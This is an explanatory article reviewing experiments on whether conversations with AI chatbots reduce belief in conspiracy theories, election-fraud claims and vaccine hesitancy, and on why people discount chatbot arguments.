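# Can AI chatbots change political and vaccine beliefs, and why do people reject their answers?

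## How belief change is measured, and two explanations of why people resist

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on text and produces written answers, and a chatbot is an LLM that people converse with. Psychologists and political scientists have run randomized experiments to test whether a short conversation with a chatbot can change what people believe. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published the best-known of the early experiments, on conspiracy beliefs, in 2024. Later experiments have covered vaccines, climate change, economic policy and political candidates. On average, participants move some way towards the position the chatbot argues for, but many barely move, and this seems to be partly because they distrust the chatbot.

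One possible explanation for why people resist is motivated reasoning, which psychologists have long described. It means judging evidence partly by whether it supports a conclusion one wants to reach. Another is source discounting, which means giving a message less weight because of who says it, as a buyer does with a salesman's praise of a car. Druckman and McGrath argue in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* (2018) that people who reject evidence because the conclusion is unwelcome will keep rejecting it until their motive changes, whereas people who doubt the source need evidence of a kind they find credible.

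### Rate, converse, rate again

In nearly all the experiments, researchers ask participants how strongly they hold a belief, randomly assign them to a chatbot conversation or a control condition (whatever the comparison group gets instead), and then ask about the belief again. Some researchers ask again days or weeks later to see how much of the change has lasted.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) ran a version of this with American adults to test whether warnings about political bias make ChatGPT less persuasive. Participants saw pairs of opposed statements on six economic topics. One statement in each pair was what most academic economists consider a misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants chose the statement closer to their own view and rated their agreement with it from 0 to 4. Of 2,414 people,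 93% agreed at least moderately with one or more of the misconceptions, and they then discussed one of these with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence. Participants then answered the same question again, and anyone who had switched to the economists' statement scored 0. In the group that got no warning, average agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points.

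It is tempting to read that 1.20 as the effect of the conversation, but it is probably somewhat too high. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people whose first answer was high. Some of those people had picked a high number partly by chance, and would have picked a lower one the second time without any conversation. Others may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Every group in the study talked to ChatGPT, so the data cannot show how much of the fall comes from such things. (The comparison between people with and without a warning escapes the problem, since both groups should drift alike.) A control group that has no persuasive conversation supplies the missing number:

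effect = (average change among people who had the conversation) − (average change among people who did not)

The measured effect depends heavily on what the control group gets. Suppose, with invented figures, that a conversation about a vaccine raises its safety rating by 12 points out of 100, a conversation about an unrelated subject raises it by 2, and an official leaflet raises it by 9. The vaccine conversation then has an effect of 10 points compared with the unrelated conversation and 3 points compared with the leaflet. A health agency can use the first figure to judge whether the conversation works at all, and the second to judge whether it is worth replacing its leaflets. Researchers often convert such differences into Cohen's d, the size of an effect in standard deviations, where about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, d is 0.40 compared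 with the unrelated conversation and 0.12 compared with the leaflet.

This makes it risky to compare results across studies. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, a book then still in draft, Coppock (2019) puts the typical effect of an op-ed, a video advertisement or a summary of a scientific finding at around 5 percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation. Scores in DiGiuseppe and Robison's unwarned group fell by 1.20 points, or 84% of a standard deviation. This doesn't show that ChatGPT is eight times as persuasive as an op-ed, because Coppock's figure compares randomly chosen readers with non-readers, while the other compares people selected for high scores with their own earlier answers. A real gap may well remain when both are measured the same way.

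Effects also shrink over time. Coppock reports that between a third and a half of a persuasive message's original effect remains after ten days, and there is little evidence about what happens later. An experiment that ends with the conversation therefore measures the effect when it is largest.

### What the ratings stand for

"Changing someone's mind" can refer to several outcomes, and one can change without the others. A belief is a view about a fact, such as whether a vaccine is safe. Certainty is how sure the person is of it. Druckman and McGrath model a belief as a best guess plus a degree of confidence in it, and a conversation may lower the confidence without changing the guess. An attitude is an evaluation, such as favouring a school vaccine requirement. Vaccination intention is how likely people say they are to vaccinate, and uptake is whether the vaccination happens. Other factors,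 such as cost, a doctor's advice and free time, affect each step from belief to uptake, so a large change in belief can produce little or no change in behaviour.

Whether people like a speaker is a separate question from whether the speaker persuades them. Coppock gives the example of an imaginary uncle who argues for a border wall at Thanksgiving. After hearing the argument, his progressive niece or nephew likes him 8 out of 100, instead of the 90 it would have been without it, but supports other border security spending slightly more, at 25 instead of 20. When researchers report that people "reject" a message, they sometimes mean only that people dislike it. Participants who call a chatbot biased or unpersuasive may still have shifted their views towards its position.

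Survey answers can differ from what people believe. A respondent may answer a factual question in a way that shows support for a party or stays consistent with an earlier answer. Druckman and McGrath call this motivated responding. It can make a belief look more resistant to change than it is, in a chatbot experiment as easily as in any other survey.

### Motivated reasoning

The modern theory comes largely from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), a review of experiments in social psychology. Kunda distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. A directional goal biases which memories and rules of inference come to mind. For instance, people who want to believe they will do well academically recall more of their past successes than of their failures. They do not notice this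 selection, so the conclusion feels objective to them.

Kunda also described a limit that popular accounts tend to leave out. People reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a justification that looks reasonable, and strong enough evidence will often make them accept a conclusion they don't want. The theory therefore leaves room for persuasion, and a chatbot that can answer each objection as it comes up might be well suited to exhausting a person's justifications.

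Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, tested the theory on politics in two experiments with 126 and 136 students. The students reported their attitudes to gun control or affirmative action, then rated the strength of eight arguments, four on each side, which the researchers had taken from interest groups and party platforms. Taber and Lodge repeatedly asked them to set their feelings aside, but students with strong attitudes or good political knowledge still rated the arguments for their own side as stronger. On average, the students, who were timed by computer, spent only a second or two longer reading opposing arguments, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The knowledgeable and the strongly committed, however, spent between a quarter and a half more time on them. When the students in the second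 experiment wrote down their thoughts, almost all those about opposing arguments were attacks.

This is disconfirmation bias, the tendency to scrutinize and argue against claims that contradict one's views while accepting claims that support them with little scrutiny. Edwards and Smith had described the same pattern in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996). Taber and Lodge added that it can drive people further apart. After reading the balanced set of arguments on affirmative action, the most knowledgeable third of the students held attitudes about 27% more extreme than before.

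The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that people resist changing a belief less to protect the belief itself than to protect their standing among people with whom they share ties and values. He treats party mostly as a convenient proxy for such ties. His research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, lists the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV) among the issues that this kind of reasoning polarizes, along with climate change and gun control. A parent in a community that distrusts the vaccine could lose standing there by changing sides, however good the chatbot's arguments are.

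### Source discounting, with numbers

Research on source credibility, meaning how expert and honest the audience thinks the speaker is, goes back at least to Carl Hovland and colleagues in the early 1950s. Druckman and McGrath stress that credibility depends on the audience's judgment. A scientist may think a report from a national academy deserves belief, but the report has low credibility for a reader who thinks the academy has an agenda. That judgment alone doesn't reveal the reader's motives.

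Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much a message should count. The person begins with a prior, which is how likely they think the claim is before hearing anything new. They then ask how much more probable the message would be if the claim were true than if it were false. That is the likelihood ratio, and

odds after the message = odds before the message × likelihood ratio

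Suppose someone thinks the probability that a vaccine is safe is 0.30, which is odds of 3 to 7, and a chatbot tells them it is safe. If they regard the chatbot as 90% reliable, they expect it to say "safe" with probability 0.90 when the vaccine is safe and 0.10 when it is not. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the odds become 27 to 7 and the probability rises to about 0.79.

Now suppose the person thinks there is an 80% chance that the company built the chatbot to say "safe" whatever the truth, and a 20% chance that it is the 90% reliable adviser. The probability of hearing "safe" is then 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.98 if the vaccine is safe, and 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.82 if it is not. The ratio is 0.98/0.82, about 1.2, so the person's probability that the vaccine is safe rises only from 0.30 to 0.34. The results for other degrees of suspicion follow.

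| Chance that the chatbot says "safe" regardless | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "safe" after the message |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0 | 0.79 |
| 20% | 3.3 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 0.43 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.30 |

Even a 20% suspicion removes more than two fifths of the gain. Coppock gives a similar example of a climate sceptic who thinks scientists would report warming with probability 0.99 if it were real and 0.98 if it were not. After scientists report warming, the sceptic's probability that it is real rises from 0.01 to 0.0101.

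By the same arithmetic, the person in the example also becomes more suspicious of the chatbot. Because they thought the vaccine was probably unsafe, the answer "safe" seems more likely to come from a rigged chatbot than from an honest one, and their suspicion rises from 0.80 to 0.92. For someone who began with the same suspicion but was 90% sure the vaccine is safe, it would rise only to 0.83. This difference doesn't depend on either person wanting a particular answer to be true. Coppock makes a parallel point about people who mark down scientific studies whose conclusions they doubt.

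The example is limited because it treats the message as a conclusion without reasons. Chatbots mostly give reasons, and a person can check some of them without trusting the chatbot, so distrust should reduce persuasion less in those cases. Bayes' rule also doesn't restrict the probabilities people put into it. The 80% might be based on experience with corporate chatbots or on nothing, and a person might have chosen it to avoid an unwelcome conclusion.

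### Telling the two apart

That last possibility has kept the argument going for so long. Kunda admitted at the start of the article that critics could reinterpret all the evidence for motivated reasoning as people judging what seemed plausible given their prior beliefs, with no motives involved. Kunda replied that motives work by steering ordinary thinking. Coppock does not find this convincing, because an experimenter sees only the information people receive and the attitudes they express afterward. Even Taber and Lodge had some sympathy for describing their own results as "skepticism" rather than "bias", since a considered attitude may deserve more trust than material from political opponents.

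Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, trace the difficulty of isolating political motivation to the two most common experimental designs. In one, researchers give everybody the same information and vary which party endorses it. In the other, they describe the same study methods and vary whether the result suits the reader's politics. Random assignment ensures that the variation causes any difference in response, but not that it does so through political motivation, because the variation also changes other things that affect reasoning. For example, telling a Republican that a chatbot leans left gives them a political motive to reject its answers on taxes, but also information about how far to trust those answers.

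Comparing how different kinds of people respond does not solve this problem. Researchers often look for moderators, characteristics such as party or trust in AI that make an effect larger or smaller. Druckman and McGrath discuss an experiment in which a message about the scientific consensus on climate change raised belief in human-caused warming among Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not among knowledgeable Republicans. The knowledgeable Republicans may have been defending a position, or they may equally have had little faith in climate scientists to begin with. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024) describes how even people who care only about the truth could believe fellow partisans more, because they infer that fellow partisans are more often right.

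Druckman and McGrath's criterion is that accuracy-seekers judge evidence independently of their prior belief on the question, while directional reasoners use that belief to judge how credible the evidence is. I think this is too strict, because in the vaccine example the prior affects the chatbot's credibility only through Bayes' rule. A better test would be whether people lower their trust in the source by more than their prior and their earlier opinion of the source can explain. Researchers would have to measure both before the conversation.

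One design that gets closer is to vary people's goals. In an experiment by Toby Bolsen and colleagues, which Druckman and McGrath describe, participants read about a US energy law endorsed by Democrats, Republicans or nobody. Some expected to have to justify their view of the law, which encourages accuracy, and the endorsements made no difference to their views. Without the accuracy prompt, people backed the law when their own party endorsed it and opposed it when the other party did. This is decent evidence that goals matter, but the prompt may only have made people read the details instead of relying on the endorsement as a quick cue. People can also use such cues when they are trying to be accurate.

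Another approach is to separate what people want to hear from what they expect the source to say. Suppose a parent hopes a vaccine is safe but thinks the chatbot would call any vaccine safe. A discounter should be barely reassured by its answer, while a motivated reasoner should welcome it. Or suppose a committed opponent of the vaccine hears "safe" from a source known for attacking vaccines. By Bayes' rule, the message should count for a great deal because it is surprising from that source, but a motivated reasoner should still look for a reason to reject it.

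Transcripts of chatbot conversations offer a third kind of evidence. We might expect people who have dismissed the source to answer briefly and disengage, and people with a position to defend to counter-argue, or produce arguments against the message. DiGiuseppe and Robison planned their analysis of the bias warnings around this contrast. It is useful but not decisive because, as Coppock remarks, people naturally criticize evidence they honestly think is poor.

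Kim (2025), in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, designed two experiments to separate directional goals from such confounders. The experiments had 6,020 participants in total and concerned the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law. Partisans responded to evidence against their side, but resisted it more when the context was hostile. If that holds for chatbots, the motive to resist may depend on whether the conversation feels like a partisan fight.

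### Does contrary evidence backfire?

A message backfires when it moves people away from its conclusion. Guess and Coppock trace the idea to a 1944 study of voters by Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues, who noticed a few "boomerangs" among people who resented what they had read or heard. In a much-cited 2014 study, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues gave American parents one of four messages in favour of the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. None raised parents' intention to vaccinate a future child. One message, which corrected the claim that the vaccine causes autism, reduced belief in that claim, so measuring only belief would have made it look successful. But it also lowered the intention to vaccinate among the parents with the least favourable attitudes.

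Later researchers tested for backfire and mostly did not find it. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three large survey experiments under conditions that should have favoured it and found none. Nyhan himself worked with some of the researchers who got similar results. Coppock (2022), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, called backfire "rare to nonexistent".

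Coppock finds that opposed groups usually move in the same direction and by similar amounts. In one experiment, participants read an op-ed in which the Republican senator Rand Paul argued for a flat tax. Democrats and Republicans started more than a point apart on a seven-point scale in an online sample, and about two and a half points apart in a sample of policy professionals. In both samples, members of both parties moved towards Paul's position by between half a point and a point, and they disagreed about as much afterwards as before.

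Whether people change their beliefs by "similar amounts" depends on the scale. In the vaccine example, a fully trusted chatbot moves a doubter from 0.30 to 0.79, but moves someone who starts at 0.90 only to 0.99. Both people applied a likelihood ratio of 9, but measuring the change in percentage points makes the second person seem to have barely responded.

Parallel movement does not rule out motivated reasoning. In *Conversation Among Critics* (2023), a discussion between Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, the political scientist Andrew Little said it was a mistake to think the theory implied backfire, since in formal models motives mostly weaken the effect of evidence and seldom reverse it. Druckman added that Coppock had neither measured nor manipulated anyone's motives. A clear case of backfire would not prove motivated reasoning either because, as Druckman and McGrath point out, a listener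 who thinks a speaker is well informed but has opposed interests can sensibly do the reverse of what the speaker recommends.

Coppock sets aside group cues, the signals that tell people which side a position belongs to. John Sides, another critic, doubted that much political information reaches people without them. Little replied that a cue's effect may be limited, because hearing a party's position again adds nothing, while a persuader can always offer a new argument.

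## Conversations with people who believe conspiracy theories

A conspiracy theory explains an important event as a secret plot by powerful people. Psychologists often treat belief in such theories as the standard example of resistance to evidence. One common account is that the theory meets a need, such as for certainty or a feeling of control, and that believers protect it through motivated reasoning. They can also dismiss almost any source, because anyone who disputes the theory might be part of the plot. If a few minutes with a chatbot can weaken these beliefs, it is hard to argue that strongly held beliefs cannot change.

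### A fall of about 20%

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they didn't address enough of the specific evidence that had convinced each believer. Committed believers often know more about their theory than the people who argue with them, and two believers in the same theory may rely on quite different evidence. An LLM can draw on enough information to answer most of what a believer brings up.

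The researchers reported on 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory in their own words and gave the evidence they thought supported it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarized this in a single statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who gave it at least 50. The model was then given the person's rating and reasons and told to "very effectively persuade" them to drop the belief. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. People in the control group talked to the same model about a neutral subject, and everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

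In the first of two studies, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points. In both, people who discussed their theory lost about a fifth of their initial belief. The average participant therefore still leaned towards the theory afterwards, though in the first study 27% ended below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers contacted the first study's participants again after ten days and two months, and found no significant change in belief since the conversation. By contrast, the persuasive messages Coppock describes lose at least half their effect within ten days.

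These falls correspond to Cohen's d values of 1.15 and 0.79, which are very large for a few minutes of text. They are this large partly because everyone had to start in the upper half of the scale, so the first ratings were close together, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. With a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the earlier vaccine example, the second study's 12.3-point fall would have given a d of 0.49.

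In 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern, a notice that alerts readers to possible problems while the editors look into them. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the paper's authors had found that their analysis did not apply the screening rules as described, and that a coding error had put stray rows into the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers and still show a fall of about 20% that persisted over two months, but the more exact figures above come from the original version. Brendan Nyhan, who led the 2014 vaccine study, said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

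### Which part of the conversation matters

Belief in the theory might have fallen because the chatbot supplied evidence against it, because the chatbot was polite and patient, or because the researchers had introduced the chatbot as neutral. Even the order of the questions might have produced some of the fall. To find out what mattered, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature at a time in the two studies reported in *Just the Facts*. The first used GPT-4 with 1,290 believers, and the second used the newer GPT-5.2 with 903.

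| Study | Version | What changed | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard conversation | Nothing | 10.9 |
| 1 | Belief first | Participants rated the belief before setting out their evidence | 10.3 |
| 1 | General statement | The statement they rated left out their evidence | 13.3 |
| 1 | Open aim | Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
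| 1 | Debate | The researchers presented the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | Inform only | The AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | Short replies | The AI wrote about half as many words | 13.8 |
| 1 | No facts | The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| 2 | Standard conversation | Nothing | 14.6 |
| 2 | Single message | One tailored message replaced the conversation | 11.8 |
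| 2 | Unrelated conversation | The AI discussed pets, firefighters or the medical system | 1.4 |

Ratings fell by only 1.4 points after the unrelated conversation, in which nobody argued with the belief, compared with 14.6 points in the standard version. Unusually high first answers that drift back down therefore explain little of the larger fall.

Belief ratings fell by about as much when participants gave their first rating before writing out their evidence as when they gave it just afterwards, as in the 2024 studies. The two groups also started close together, at 82.5 and 80.5. This suggests that the fall did not happen because writing out the evidence had briefly raised the first rating, which would then have dropped back whatever the chatbot wrote. Participants might also have been admitting only that one piece of evidence was wrong, since the statement they rated often mentioned it,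 but leaving the evidence out of the statement made no detectable difference.

The single message had about 79% of the effect of the whole conversation, with an uncertainty range of 58% to just over 100%. Back-and-forth may add something, but the chatbot evidently doesn't need several rounds to persuade people.

Friendliness seems to matter little. When researchers told the model to inform or to be brief, it did much less to build rapport but kept most of its evidence, and belief fell about as much as before. In the no-facts version, the model was as friendly as usual, but belief hardly fell. It told people that the theory was false, then used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, such as asking believers in a 9/11 plot to think about the victims and first responders. Those conversations contained an average of 0.7 specific empirical claims (for example, that the flag on the moon had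 a rod along its top edge), compared with about 13 in the other versions. When participants who had become less certain explained why, they mostly mentioned facts and logic that addressed their own claims, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. Boissin, Costello and colleagues found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) that belief also falls when people think the chatbot is human.

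This is strong evidence that factual argument drives most of the effect, but the no-facts instruction removed evidence, citations and reasoning together, and nobody knows which matters most. People who have just explained their evidence may also find a parable evasive, which would make the no-facts version look worse than an ordinary conversation with little evidence. The "facts" don't have to support a true conclusion either. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models raised belief in conspiracy theories when made to argue for them.

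The similar results for the other versions are less precise than they appear in the table. Each comparison in the first study could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, which is more than half of the standard effect. For example, telling people in advance that the chatbot would try to change their minds had no detectable effect, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of six points to a gain of two and a half.

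### Theories that are only days old

Every version in *Just the Facts* that used evidence tailored it to the participant's own reasons, so the experiments cannot show how much the tailoring contributes. For well-known theories, the model can also draw on rebuttals assembled over years. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) studied theories so new that few rebuttals existed, and compared the chatbot with a fixed list of facts.

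The researchers ran the first experiment 3 to 11 days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024, with 472 people who held conspiratorial views of the event. They ran the second, with 1,042 such participants, 6 to 8 days after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In each experiment, they assigned half the participants to a conversation with Google's Gemini, which they had instructed to argue against the participant's theory. A quarter debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions, and the remaining quarter read 15 checked facts about the event, with citations to news organizations.

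In the Trump experiment, the conversation lowered participants' belief in their own theory by 7.0 points more than in the pets group and 5.6 points more than in the list group. In the Kirk experiment, the differences were 7.5 and 6.5 points. The list alone therefore lowered belief by only about a point relative to the pets group. This suggests that tailoring matters a good deal, although the conversation, unlike the list, also took several minutes and set out to persuade.

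The public knew almost nothing about the motives of the man who shot Trump. In conversations about the shooting, the model relied less on facts and logic than it did with older theories, and more on questions, advice to check sources and reminders of how much was still unknown. Belief still fell nearly as much as in the Kirk experiment, where more information was available. So a chatbot can reduce belief in a plot somewhat by pointing out that the evidence for it is thin, even when there is little evidence against it. The effects in both experiments were smaller than those found in 2024, but these participants also started with weaker belief, around 64 out of 100, which left less room for it to fall.

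The conversation did not raise trust in the official explanation of the Trump shooting, perhaps because officials had not yet offered a clear one. It raised trust in the official account of Kirk's death by 5 points compared with the pets conversation, but not significantly more than the list did. Support for political violence was already low in the Kirk experiment and did not change. The model's information was sometimes out of date, and in 34 conversations, 7 of them with people who counted as conspiracy believers, it wrongly told participants that nobody had murdered Kirk.

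Costello and Rabb's team also tested whether the conversations made people less inclined to see a conspiracy behind the next event. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had discussed the shooting with the chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the truth about a second assassination attempt would stay hidden. But only 270 believers had returned, and the researchers had not preregistered the experiment by recording their planned analyses before collecting the data. They did preregister the Kirk experiment and its follow-up. A month later, people who had discussed Kirk's death with the chatbot were no less conspiratorial than the others about a recent attack on a church in Michigan. They scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, but the difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned. The Kirk study should count for more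 because it was larger and preregistered, so there is little reason yet to expect one conversation to protect people against the next theory.

### Beliefs tied to prejudice and party

People may easily give up a theory about last week's news because they have not yet built other beliefs on it. Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a harder case, since they are centuries old and often go together with dislike of Jews. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* describes a preregistered experiment that Rabb, Levontin and colleagues ran in January 2025 with 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one of six such theories, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. One group discussed their belief with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a second talked to the model about working from home, and a third only read a statement, without arguments, that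 their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

Belief fell by 13.1 points more after the debunking conversation than after the one about working from home, and by 9.3 points more than after the bare statement. The 13.1-point difference is about the same as for the ordinary conspiracy theories of 2024, so debunking also reduced beliefs connected with prejudice. But the effect was smaller among the people who believed the six theories most strongly and those who liked Jews least.

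The participants' reasons also varied widely, which would make them hard to address with a fixed text. Depending on the theory, between 31% and 60% of the claims supporting it were each made by only one participant.

About five weeks later, 896 of the participants answered again. In the group that had talked to the debunking chatbot, average belief had fallen from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 just after it, and had since risen only to 70.3. But the researchers estimate that only about half of the original effect remained, largely because belief in the control group had fallen in the meantime. Attitudes towards Jews did not change on average. They became 7 points more favourable (out of 100) among the 266 people who had started with an unfavourable view, but the groups no longer differed significantly when compared directly at the follow-up. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organization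 that campaigns against antisemitism, supported the study.

Party loyalty has not prevented belief change either. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Participants who discussed their claims with a fact-checking chatbot before the 2024 election became less confident in them than people who talked about something else or simply read that the claim was incorrect. A version of the chatbot that appealed to the person's values did no better than one that tailored only the information. The size of the effect also did not reliably differ by party in the Trump and Kirk experiments.

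### Whether people really changed their minds

Participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. The bare statement in the antisemitism study helps test for this, because anyone who reads that their belief is a dangerous conspiracy theory can tell which answer the researchers would welcome. It lowered belief by about 4 points more than the control conversation did, less than a third of the full effect. The no-facts chatbot also made its opinion clear, and the fall was similarly small. If politeness explained most of the effect, telling people the chatbot's aim in advance should have increased the fall, but it did not. Someone who has debated for eight minutes might still feel more obliged to concede a few points than someone who has read one sentence, but such a concession would probably not last two months.

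Another objection is that the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to talk. The people in *Just the Facts* had signed up for a paid online study without knowing that it concerned conspiracy theories, and relatively few left when they found out, so they had not gone looking for a debate. But outside an experiment, somebody has to choose to start the conversation. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) examined data from the public website where Costello and colleagues let anyone argue with their chatbot for free. Of those who finished a conversation, 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. There was no control group, and the users were not typical believers. About 68% leaned Democratic, more held doctorates than had stopped at a high school diploma, and a few claimed to believe that birds aren't real. Most visitors to the site never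 completed a conversation. Unpaid people can evidently change their minds too, but the website data are little evidence of whether committed believers would choose to talk to the chatbot.

Many of these beliefs may also never have been strong. In the first 2024 study, 72% of participants named a conspiracy theory they believed, more than earlier surveys would suggest, and some may have picked one because they were asked to. A high belief rating doesn't prove commitment, so it is better to look at people who said the theory was important to them. Among those in the 2024 studies who called it extremely important to their view of the world, the effect was 5.8 points, less than half the average, and the margin of error runs from almost zero to 11 points. In the second study of *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 9.8 points relative to the control group among people who rated their theory very important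 or higher, and by 14.7 points among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Loosely held beliefs therefore probably inflate the average, but beliefs that people consider important also weaken. The most devoted believers may be missing from these studies because they may not take online surveys.

### How much room is left for motivated reasoning

A strong version of motivated reasoning, on which people who want to believe a theory are closed to evidence against it, does not fit these results. It predicts almost no movement where people have most at stake. Kahan's account suggests that a theory shared by one's friends should be especially hard to give up, yet in *Just the Facts* even the quarter of participants with the most agreement among friends and family lowered their ratings by 7.3 points more than the control group. Agreement among friends and family had no clear influence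 on the size of the effect. (The researchers measured only how many close people agreed, which is not the same as what a person would lose by disagreeing with them.)

The results are consistent with Kunda's more moderate theory, which implies that a chatbot should weaken a belief by rebutting people's own justifications for it, but not by telling stories. The smaller effects among people with more invested in a conspiracy theory also seem to reflect a motive to keep believing it, but they would appear without one if those people had stronger priors or trusted the chatbot less. In *Just the Facts*, people who already considered the usual counterarguments weak changed their beliefs less, and either explanation could account for this too.

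People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more. Across three experiments with 2,594 people, Costello and colleagues found that each step up a seven-point trust scale went with an extra 2.1 points of belief change, which would add up to nearly 13 points between the two ends of the scale. Trust was not essential, though, since people with fairly low trust still moved by 10.7 points. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a separate team, concludes that chatbots succeed despite being recognizable as AI.

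Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much resistance remained. If the ratings are read as probabilities, the standard conversation with GPT-5.2 took the average believer from odds of about 4 to 1 in favour of the theory to about 2 to 1. That shift would be right if the evidence were only twice as likely if the theory is false as if it is true, but the evidence that the moon landings happened, for example, is much stronger than that. In the earlier vaccine example, someone would respond this weakly if they thought there was a little under a 40% chance that the chatbot would give the same answer whatever the truth. That suspicion would have been justified here, because the model had instructions to argue against whatever theory the participant named. Responses also varied widely. Of those who had leaned towards their theory, 23% ended up leaning against it, while others did not move at all.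 When the researchers in the first study asked people whose belief had not fallen why the chatbot had failed to persuade them, some said it lacked depth or evidence, and others said it was biased or untrustworthy.

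## Chatbots and parents' decisions about the HPV vaccine

The conspiracy experiments measured belief with a rating on a screen, but changing a parent's mind about a vaccine protects the child only if it leads to an appointment. Researchers have tested whether conversations with chatbots lead to appointments for the HPV vaccine, and whether chatbots work better than official leaflets. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions*, note that the vaccine prevents about 90% of HPV-related cancers, but only around 60% of American adolescents have had it.

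The trials seem to contradict each other, mostly because they compared their chatbots with different alternatives and counted different outcomes as success. In China, parents with access to a chatbot were nearly four times as likely as other parents to book or obtain the vaccine for their daughters. In the US, Canada and the UK, a chatbot did no better than an official web page and did not measurably increase vaccination.

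### Three minutes with a chatbot or a leaflet

For *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2026), Sehgal, Rai and colleagues recruited 1,297 parents online in the US, Canada and the UK. Each had a child aged about 11 to 17 who had not had the HPV vaccine, or might not have had it. The parents rated how likely they were to vaccinate the child within 12 months on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating at the start was 27, according to a summary by the medical news site ReachMD, *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026).

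The researchers randomly assigned the parents to four groups. One got no message. Another read 589 to 680 words from their own country's health agency, which stayed on the screen for at least three minutes. The other two talked for at least three minutes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had instructions to encourage vaccination and information about the parent's main reason for hesitating. In one of these groups, it wrote in its default style, with long answers and bullet points, while in the other it was more conversational and kept each message to three sentences.

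| Group | Effect straight afterwards (Cohen's d, compared with no message) | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official materials | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Default chatbot | 0.48 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Conversational chatbot | 0.33 | 0.11 | No clear effect |

Immediately afterwards, parents who had read the official materials rated vaccination 13.5 points more likely than those who had received no message. Ratings were about as high after the default chatbot and 5 points lower after the conversational one. Parents spent more time with the chatbots than on the materials. In the 2025 preprint, an earlier version of the paper, they averaged just under four minutes on the materials, a little over four with the conversational chatbot and just over five with the default one.

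The leaflet may have done so well because it was denser. Sehgal's team used a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, to score every sentence for 23 persuasion strategies. The leaflet scored nearly twice as high as the average chatbot conversation for evidence, and more than twice as high for explaining that the vaccine prevents cancer. The chatbots used much of their text for listening, sympathizing and inviting questions. This fits the finding of Costello, Pennycook and Rand that persuasion comes mostly from facts and little from rapport.

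Among parents who talked to the chatbots, though, those who were given more evidence had lower intentions to vaccinate afterwards, while those whose chatbot mentioned trusted experts had higher ones. This is probably not a reason to cut the evidence. Sehgal and colleagues point out that parents steer these conversations, and those least inclined to vaccinate may be the ones who ask for proof. The results also don't establish that short messages are worse. The two chatbots in the preprint differed by about 3 points, which could easily be chance, and in *Just the Facts* shorter replies worked as well as long ones.

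### A larger trial with a similar result

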